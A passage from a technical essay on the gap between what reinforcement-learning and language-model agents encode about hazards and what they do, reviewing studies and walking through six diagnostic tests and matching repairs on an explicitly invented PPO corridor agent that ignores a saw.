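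*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case closer to the saw in the corridor. The agent, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Moving into a wall wastes a step. The researchers examined three decisions in which the agent tried to walk into a wall. When they asked the model about the same grid, it correctly answered each time that the chosen direction was blocked.

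The harm was avoidable and the answer was correct, but there are only three cases, and the researchers chose them because they were failures. The answers also came from separate runs of the model, and a question about the cell on the left may lead the model to check a cell it hadn't checked when it chose its move. This is plausible because, in 15 other states, the model's answers about walls were always right, while probes of its activations at decision time were right 73 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction. But the probes may have missed information that was there.

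### Beliefs and preferences decoded from activations

Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure the gap without asking the agent questions, across 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the values that best explain the agent's choices.

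They then divided the shortfall of each action into two parts:

Δ = R + I

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the best single action given its decoded belief. I is the extra value the agent could expect if it knew the state for certain.

Suppose the corridor agent's activations indicate a 70 per cent chance that the open alcove is on the left and a 30 per cent chance that it is on the right. Dodging to the correct side returns 0, and any other action returns −1. Dodging left is the best single action, with an expected return of −0.3. An agent that stays on the path gets −1, so R, the loss from failing to act on the decoded belief, is 0.7. Knowing which side is open would raise the best expected return from −0.3 to 0, so I, the loss from lacking that knowledge, is 0.3.

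The researchers compared actions chosen straight from the prompt with actions chosen after written reasoning. Reasoning made the actions more consistent with the decoded beliefs but made those beliefs less precise. R fell from 0.467 to 0.268 but I rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so Δ fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. On states that the probe had not been trained on, its exact accuracy in decoding position fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent.

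The estimates of R depend on how well the inferred values explain the agent's choices. On new states, the inferred values predicted 29.2 per cent of the actions the agent chose without reasoning and 45.2 per cent of those it chose after reasoning. Guessing among the four directions would predict 25 per cent. If the inferred values are wrong, an action can look inconsistent with the agent's preferences when it isn't. Part of the fall in R after reasoning may therefore come from the better fit.

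### Whether the statement drives the action

The main objection to all four studies is that a model might write an accurate warning while its action depends on something other than the information in that warning, such as a habit of repeating familiar actions.

In the bandit and stock-management tasks, the model writes its reasoning while making the decision, so the evidence of what it knows doesn't come from a separate question. But neither study changed the reasoning to test whether the action would change. In the bandit task, an experimenter could alter the written UCB scores and check whether the model pressed a different button. Deb and Krishnan note that an agent may track a problem without mentioning it, so its rationales give only a lower bound on what it knows.

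Tang and colleagues' questions are separate from the action, but their proposed remedy partly addresses this objection. A second copy of the model checks each proposed action and returns a critique if it finds a risk, and the agent then tries again. Another component first restates the situation in general terms, as in the knowledge test. Across the eight models reported, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14 to 69 per cent. A model's judgment of risk can therefore change what the agent does when the system adds that judgment to the agent's input. However, safety instructions in the prompt alone raised the average to 45 per cent, so many of the original failures may have occurred because the prompt only asked the agent to complete the task.

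Okcu and colleagues tested the influence of reasoning directly by editing it. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The added sentence always changed the model's preferred move when the model gave its eventual action a probability below 70 per cent, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

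Editing the activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push. Being able to decode information from activations therefore doesn't guarantee control over behaviour. These edits targeted the agent's choice of action, not its knowledge of walls, so they don't show whether the agent used that knowledge.

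The added sentence also named a move, so the result shows that a written conclusion can drive the action, but not that a written fact such as "the left is blocked" would. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) uses a poker simulator to separate two steps, the one from reasoning to conclusion and the one from conclusion to action.

When Claude Sonnet 5 left its shelves empty, it was acting on its written conclusion. That conclusion was wrong, so making its actions follow its conclusions more closely would not have prevented the failure.

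## How to find the cause in a trained agent

A repair that works for one cause may do nothing for another. More exploration, for example, can help an agent that has never tried the alcove, but not one whose camera image is too coarse to show the saw. The six tests below, run in order, can distinguish the causes.

The example agent in this section and its measurements are invented. It is a PPO agent with separate policy and value networks. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and a collision with a saw ends the episode with no reward. Some saws retract in time, so walking on isn't always fatal. The agent passes one open alcove, ten steps before it would meet the saw. Its programmers trained it in corridors without saws, then added saws to 4 per cent of the corridors for the last 100,000 episodes. The value prediction now falls when a saw comes into view, but the agent nearly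 always walks on.

### Step 1: Check the policy's own observation

The engineer should check the policy network's input, which may differ from the picture on the monitor. The invented game draws frames of 256 by 256 pixels and shrinks them to 64 by 64. At the alcove, the saw is 20 pixels wide before shrinking and 5 after. A small network trained to detect saws in the shrunken frames is right on 99 per cent of new frames, so the shrunken frames still contain enough information to detect the saw.

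A score near 50 per cent would have meant that the input was missing. The engineer should also compare the inputs of the two networks, because an asymmetric critic may get the saw's position from the simulator.

Some hazards only become apparent over several steps, so the test must use the whole history. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studies agents that steer a small machine with hidden states by choosing some of its input symbols. The agent earns a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepted state. The symbols so far always determine the current state, so an agent with a memory could keep track of it. To check this, Allchin trained a recurrent network directly on the correct states, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. When the same kind of network later failed under reinforcement learning, the cause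 could not be missing input or a lack of capacity.

### Step 2: Probe the actor's features

The engineer records the activations of the actor's last hidden layer on 2,000 frames, half of them with a saw, and trains a linear probe to tell the two halves apart. Every episode goes entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The probe is right on 96 per cent of the test frames. Allchin converts such figures into a recovery score,

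recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. Here the score is (0.96 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.92.

A probe can also score well by memorizing its training data. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control task measures this by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. The engineer gives each of 200 corridor layouts a random label and tests the control probe on new frames from those layouts. It scores 58 per cent, so memorization can't account for the original probe's 96 per cent. A linear probe on the raw pixels scores 71 per cent, so the actor's layers make saws easier to detect.

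*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used the raw-input comparison on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Probes trained on the agent's memory predicted where the agent would later step and which way it would push each box. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and read the activations for a single square, yet they far outperformed probes that received the board itself.

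A failed probe suggests that the feature was lost or never formed. Allchin found this with A2C on a task where the agent had to make the number of ones in a sequence even. The agents scored 0.66 of the best possible return, compared with 0.67 for random play, and the probe did no better than guessing. Allchin calls this a perception gap. In a planning gap, the probe succeeds but the reward stays low. This is closer to the case of a policy that ignores a hazard.

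A probe can succeed even if the policy doesn't use the information it detects. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) probed two robot models, Pi0.5 and GR00T N1.7, for the object they were instructed to handle. The probes identified the object almost perfectly, but the robots followed the instructions unreliably. High accuracy was to be expected, because the probes read activations at the words of the instruction, where the object's name entered the network. Features close to the action output are more informative, so the engineer chose the actor's last hidden layer.

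### Step 3: Compare matched situations

The engineer saves 500 simulator states at the alcove with a saw in view and makes a copy of each with the saw deleted. Deleting the saw raises the average V from 0.31 to 0.90 but barely changes the average probability of stepping aside, which is 0.024 with the saw and 0.020 without it.

The individual pairs matter as well as the averages, because an agent that always stepped aside in 2.4 per cent of corridors and never in the others would also average 0.024. In the invented data, the probability of stepping aside stays below 0.05 in every pair.

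One can check for distribution shift by repeating the test in corridors from training. If the agent stepped aside 95 per cent of the time there but only 2 per cent of the time in new corridors, it would have learned to respond to something the new corridors lack, such as the flashing lamp in the earlier example. The invented agent steps aside with a probability of 0.024 in both.

Deleting the saw in the simulator is more reliable than painting over it in the image, because either network might respond to the unrealistic patch. Atrey and colleagues raised the same objection to blurring. If the agent has a memory, the two versions must differ from the moment the saw first appears, or the memory will still contain information about the saw after it is deleted.

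Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) built 625 simulated kitchen scenes on this principle for *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*. Within each matched set, only the obstacle changes, for example from a baby to a vase or a cardboard box, while its position, the route and the layout stay the same. Besides clearance, they measure the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk near the obstacle, each divided by the distance to it, so a robot that passes closer at the same speed counts as less cautious.

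One study tested robot policies built on vision-language models and found that they did not consistently move more cautiously around living things, even when the prompt told them to. Yet the policies could correctly tell which obstacles called for more caution. The study compares motion with recognition rather than with a value prediction, so it is only a parallel to the invented agent. Its measurements would still be useful for a robot in the corridor, because the robot might slow down for the saw without stepping aside.

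### Step 4: Force each evasive action

The engineer restores 200 of the saved states, forces one action in each, and lets the policy choose every action after that. The engineer runs 20 continuations per state for each forced action, then repeats the test two steps later, when the agent can no longer get back to the alcove in time. The table gives the average returns.

| Forced action | At the alcove | Two steps later |
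|---|---|---|
| Walk on | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stop | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Step aside | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Stepping aside at the alcove raises the return by 0.55, so the agent loses reward by not doing so. A test that used only the last frames before the collision would have missed the policy's mistake.

The returns also provide a check on the critic. At the alcove, the agent walks on with probability 0.970, stops with probability 0.006 and steps aside with probability 0.024, so the correct value is

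0.970·0.30 + 0.006·0.28 + 0.024·0.85 ≈ 0.31

which matches the prediction.

If stepping aside had not raised the return, the engineer would have counted injuries next. Fewer injuries at the same return would have meant that the reward had no effective penalty for injury. If stepping aside had changed neither the return nor the number of injuries, there would have been no better action, and the policy would not have been at fault.

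*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a language-model agent that had kept its PPO critic. The agent does household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. At every step, the policy proposed four actions, the program tried each distinct one in a copy of the game, and the critic scored the resulting states. The agent completed 70.4 per cent of the tasks when it took the action with the best score, and 56.9 per cent when it took a majority vote among the four proposals.

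Part of this gain could come from trying actions in the copied game, which reveals whether an action finishes the task. Gao and colleagues tested this with a version that overruled the vote only when an action finished the task at once. That version reached 59.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from the critic's scores for unfinished tasks. This is strong evidence that the critic had information the policy did not act on, though the test measured success at chores, not avoidance of hazards. If the game can't be copied, a learned model can predict the next observation instead, and selecting actions this way still reached 66.4 per cent.

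Forced actions give noisy results. *ProAct* (2026) estimates a state's value by averaging the returns of several continuations. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance shrinks as the number of continuations grows. For one state of the invented agent, 20 continuations per action leave a standard error of about 0.13 on the difference of 0.55. Averaging over 200 states reduces the sampling error to about 0.01. *ProAct* saves time by using a random policy for the continuations, but here that would measure the random policy's returns instead of the trained agent's, and a random policy might fail to reach the exit after a successful dodge.

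Gao and colleagues checked the critic's rankings against only three continuations per action. Among 195 pairs of actions whose estimated success rates differed, the critic ranked 57 per cent correctly. This near-chance score is weak evidence that the critic ranks actions badly, because three continuations are too few to order similar actions reliably. If two actions truly succeed 50 and 60 per cent of the time, and their estimated rates differ, three continuations of each will put them in the right order only about 63 per cent of the time. In the 12 pairs where one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other failed in all three, the critic ranked 11 correctly.

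The critic was also more reliable when its two predictions were far apart, and was correct in 71 per cent of the quarter of cases with the largest gaps. The earlier *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's value network ranked reasoning steps at close to chance for most of training. A critic's ranking can therefore replace forced actions only when the predicted gap is large.

More continuations don't help if the agent's later behaviour leads to the same outcome whichever action is tested. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) resumed a network-repair agent from recorded states to score its actions. This method gave a score of zero to all 19 actions that a separate replay had marked as harmful. The agent never repaired the network from 85 of the 102 states tested and always did from 16, so most actions could not change the outcome. Likewise, if a second saw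 always killed the corridor agent after the alcove, walking on and stepping aside would both return 0. The engineer would then have to force the later evasive actions too, or measure survival past the first saw.

### Step 5: Inspect the training data

A PPO program normally discards its data after each update, so the engineer needs logs or has to rerun saved copies of the agent from different stages of training. In an invented example, the logs cover the last 100,000 episodes. The agent met a saw in 4,000 episodes and stepped aside in 96 of those. The average advantage estimate was +0.50 for stepping aside and −0.01 for walking on.

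Measured with forced actions, the true advantage of stepping aside is 0.85 − 0.31 = 0.54. The recorded estimate is close to that, so the agent received proper credit whenever it dodged. The problem is that it rarely dodged. With 64 episodes per update, the training data contained a dodge in front of a saw only about once in 16 updates.

The diagnosis would have been different if the agent had stepped aside in 1,500 of the 4,000 episodes, with an average estimate of +0.03. Evasion would then have been common, but the estimates would have missed most of its benefit, which would suggest late credit. If the logs had contained no saws, the diagnosis would have been distribution shift.

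Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima*, where a simulated robot arm had to pick up a peg and insert it into a tight hole. PPO learned to reach, grasp and lift the peg but never earned a reward for insertion. Once it could lift the peg, every attempt ended the same way, so the value network predicted the return they shared and the advantages shrank until only noise remained. The exploration noise also shrank, which made a chance insertion even less likely.

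The critic could also discourage the right behaviour. When the arm knocked the peg over, the predicted value of the surrounding states fell, so the arm became less likely to approach the peg again, even though most of its actions had been correct. Training records can therefore reveal that an agent avoids too much or too little.

### Step 6: Change the hazard feature inside the network

The probe from step 2 supplies a direction w in the actor's activations that separates frames with saws from frames without. The engineer adds a multiple of it to the activations h,

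h′ = h + c·w

with c large enough to move a typical frame without a saw to where frames with saws lie. The probability of stepping aside rises from 0.020 to 0.021. Twenty random directions of the same length produce changes of similar size. Adding a direction that represents gaps in the floor raises the probability of jumping from 0.03 to 0.71, so edits of this kind can control the policy. The actor's features encode the saw, but its output gives that information almost no weight.

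If adding the saw direction had instead made the agent step aside 90 per cent of the time, the policy would already have the right response, and the engineer would have to find out why real saws activate the feature too weakly.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) calls for several comparisons in such experiments, including no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. A Sokoban experiment by Bush and colleagues shows why one random edit is not enough. They built levels with a short and a long route and added their probes' directions to the agent's memory to make it take the long one. This worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Random directions of similar length worked in about 30 per cent of cases on average, but the standard deviation between them was more than 30 percentage points,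 so comparison with a single random direction could have made the real edit look either useless or perfect.

The engineer should also let the episode continue after the edit. As *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, changing an action alters the history that later decisions depend on, so measuring only one output can miss the real effect. In the corridor, an edited agent might step into the alcove and then straight back out.

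The timing of the edit matters in agents that reason before they act. Okcu and colleagues studied a language-model agent whose move was, in the median case, settled about halfway through its written reasoning. An edit after that point might not change the move, even if the agent had used the information earlier.

Engineers can also look for features without labelling any frames. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on a robot policy's activations, then holds one resulting feature at a large value while the policy runs. Very large values may never occur naturally, so the policy's response to them is weaker evidence than its response to values within the feature's normal range. Removing a feature, as in the CoinRun experiment, avoids that problem.

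### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Result that identifies it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Absent input | A classifier can't detect the hazard in the policy's observations | Larger images, a memory or another sensor |
| Lost feature | The observations show the hazard, but a probe can't find it in the actor's features | An extra prediction task for the actor's encoder |
| No better action | Forced evasion changes neither the return nor the harm | None at this point; test earlier decisions |
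| No penalty | Forced evasion reduces harm but doesn't raise the return | A changed reward or a weighted cost |
| Untried evasion | Forced evasion raises the return, but the training data contain few attempts | More episodes that start near the hazard, and more exploration there |
| Late credit | The data contain many attempts, with advantage estimates far below the true advantage | A higher λ or a critic that predicts the harm earlier |
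| Distribution shift | The agent evades the hazard in training levels but not in new ones | More varied training levels |

An agent may have several of these problems at once, so the engineer should repeat the tests from step 3 after each repair.

If the network has lost the feature, Allchin's results support adding an extra prediction task. In one experiment, the agent had to make a binary number divisible by five. At each step it also received an extra symbol, which revealed the machine's state 10 per cent of the time and was otherwise random. PPO agents with this input reached 0.90 of the best possible return. Training the network to predict the extra symbol raised this to 0.93 and made the state easier to read with the probe. The benefit was larger on sequences longer than those in training, where the score rose from 0.61 to 0.80.

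The invented agent ignores the saw because it has almost never tried stepping aside. If half of the 64 episodes in each update start at the alcove with a saw in view, the agent will meet about 33 saws per update instead of 2.6. At its present rate, it will step aside about 0.8 times per update, up from 0.06. Starting near the saw doesn't change how likely the agent is to step aside when it meets one, so the engineer should also increase exploration in those states. If the agent steps aside 10 per cent of the time there, each update will contain about three examples of it doing so.

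Increasing exploration everywhere is risky because, as Minelli and colleagues warn, enough randomness to discover the next stage of a task can also worsen performance on stages the agent has already mastered. If the program forces some dodges, it must record the actual probability of selecting them, because PPO divides by that number.

If the repair works, V with the saw in view should also rise as the agent learns to step aside, from 0.31 towards 0.85, which is close to the 0.90 predicted for an empty corridor.

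Minelli and colleagues gave the robot arm's PPO agent a minimum level of exploration noise, but it either stalled or succeeded only long after its training budget had run out. They then replaced the critic with one that predicts action values, and compared each executed action with others sampled from the same state, 32 in all. With the same minimum noise, this version escaped after roughly 650 training iterations and reached about 95 per cent of the maximum return, averaged over five runs. The invented agent steps aside in only 2.4 per cent of its encounters with saws, but 32 samples would include stepping aside in about 54 per cent of them. The comparison would still depend on an accurate action value for stepping aside, and the critic would have few executed examples to learn from.

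Gao and colleagues also used their diagnosis to repair the policy. They trained it on comparisons between actions it had proposed, using a learned model to predict each outcome and the critic to score it. One round of this training, with no task reward, raised the policy's success rate from 57.1 to 65.3 per cent. The same training with majority-vote labels left it at 56.9 per cent, so the gain came from the critic's comparisons. Their full method, which repeats this throughout training, reached 87.5 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for ordinary PPO with a similar amount of real experience.

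If the prediction error comes many steps after the action that caused it, the engineer can raise λ. With γ = 0.999, raising λ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the weight of an error 40 steps later from 0.12 to 0.64. This also makes the advantage estimates noisier, so the engineer may need larger batches.

The best-known evidence that varying the training levels helps is the CoinRun result of Langosco and colleagues. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often in the test levels. Randomizing the coin's position in more of the training levels reduced the problem further.

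The 2 per cent figure doesn't apply to every game. In the maze game, the cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller shares of varied levels in three grid-world games. Ordinary training needed about 1 per cent in one game and about 10 per cent in the other two. None of these experiments varied a hazard, so they don't show how many saws without lamps an agent must meet before it learns to respond to the saw itself.

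Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own. Training more often on high-regret levels made rare but informative levels more common. In one maze game, it was then enough for 1 per cent of levels to be varied, whereas ordinary training had needed 10 per cent. But the method has to estimate the best achievable return, and in the game with keys and chests, one version that used the best return so far as its estimate did worse than ordinary training.

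The same problem would arise if the agent had never stepped aside and the saw always hit it when it walked on. Its best return so far and its estimated regret would both be zero, so the program would treat the corridor as one where the agent has nothing left to learn. Forcing the agent into the alcove, as in step 4, would correct the estimate.
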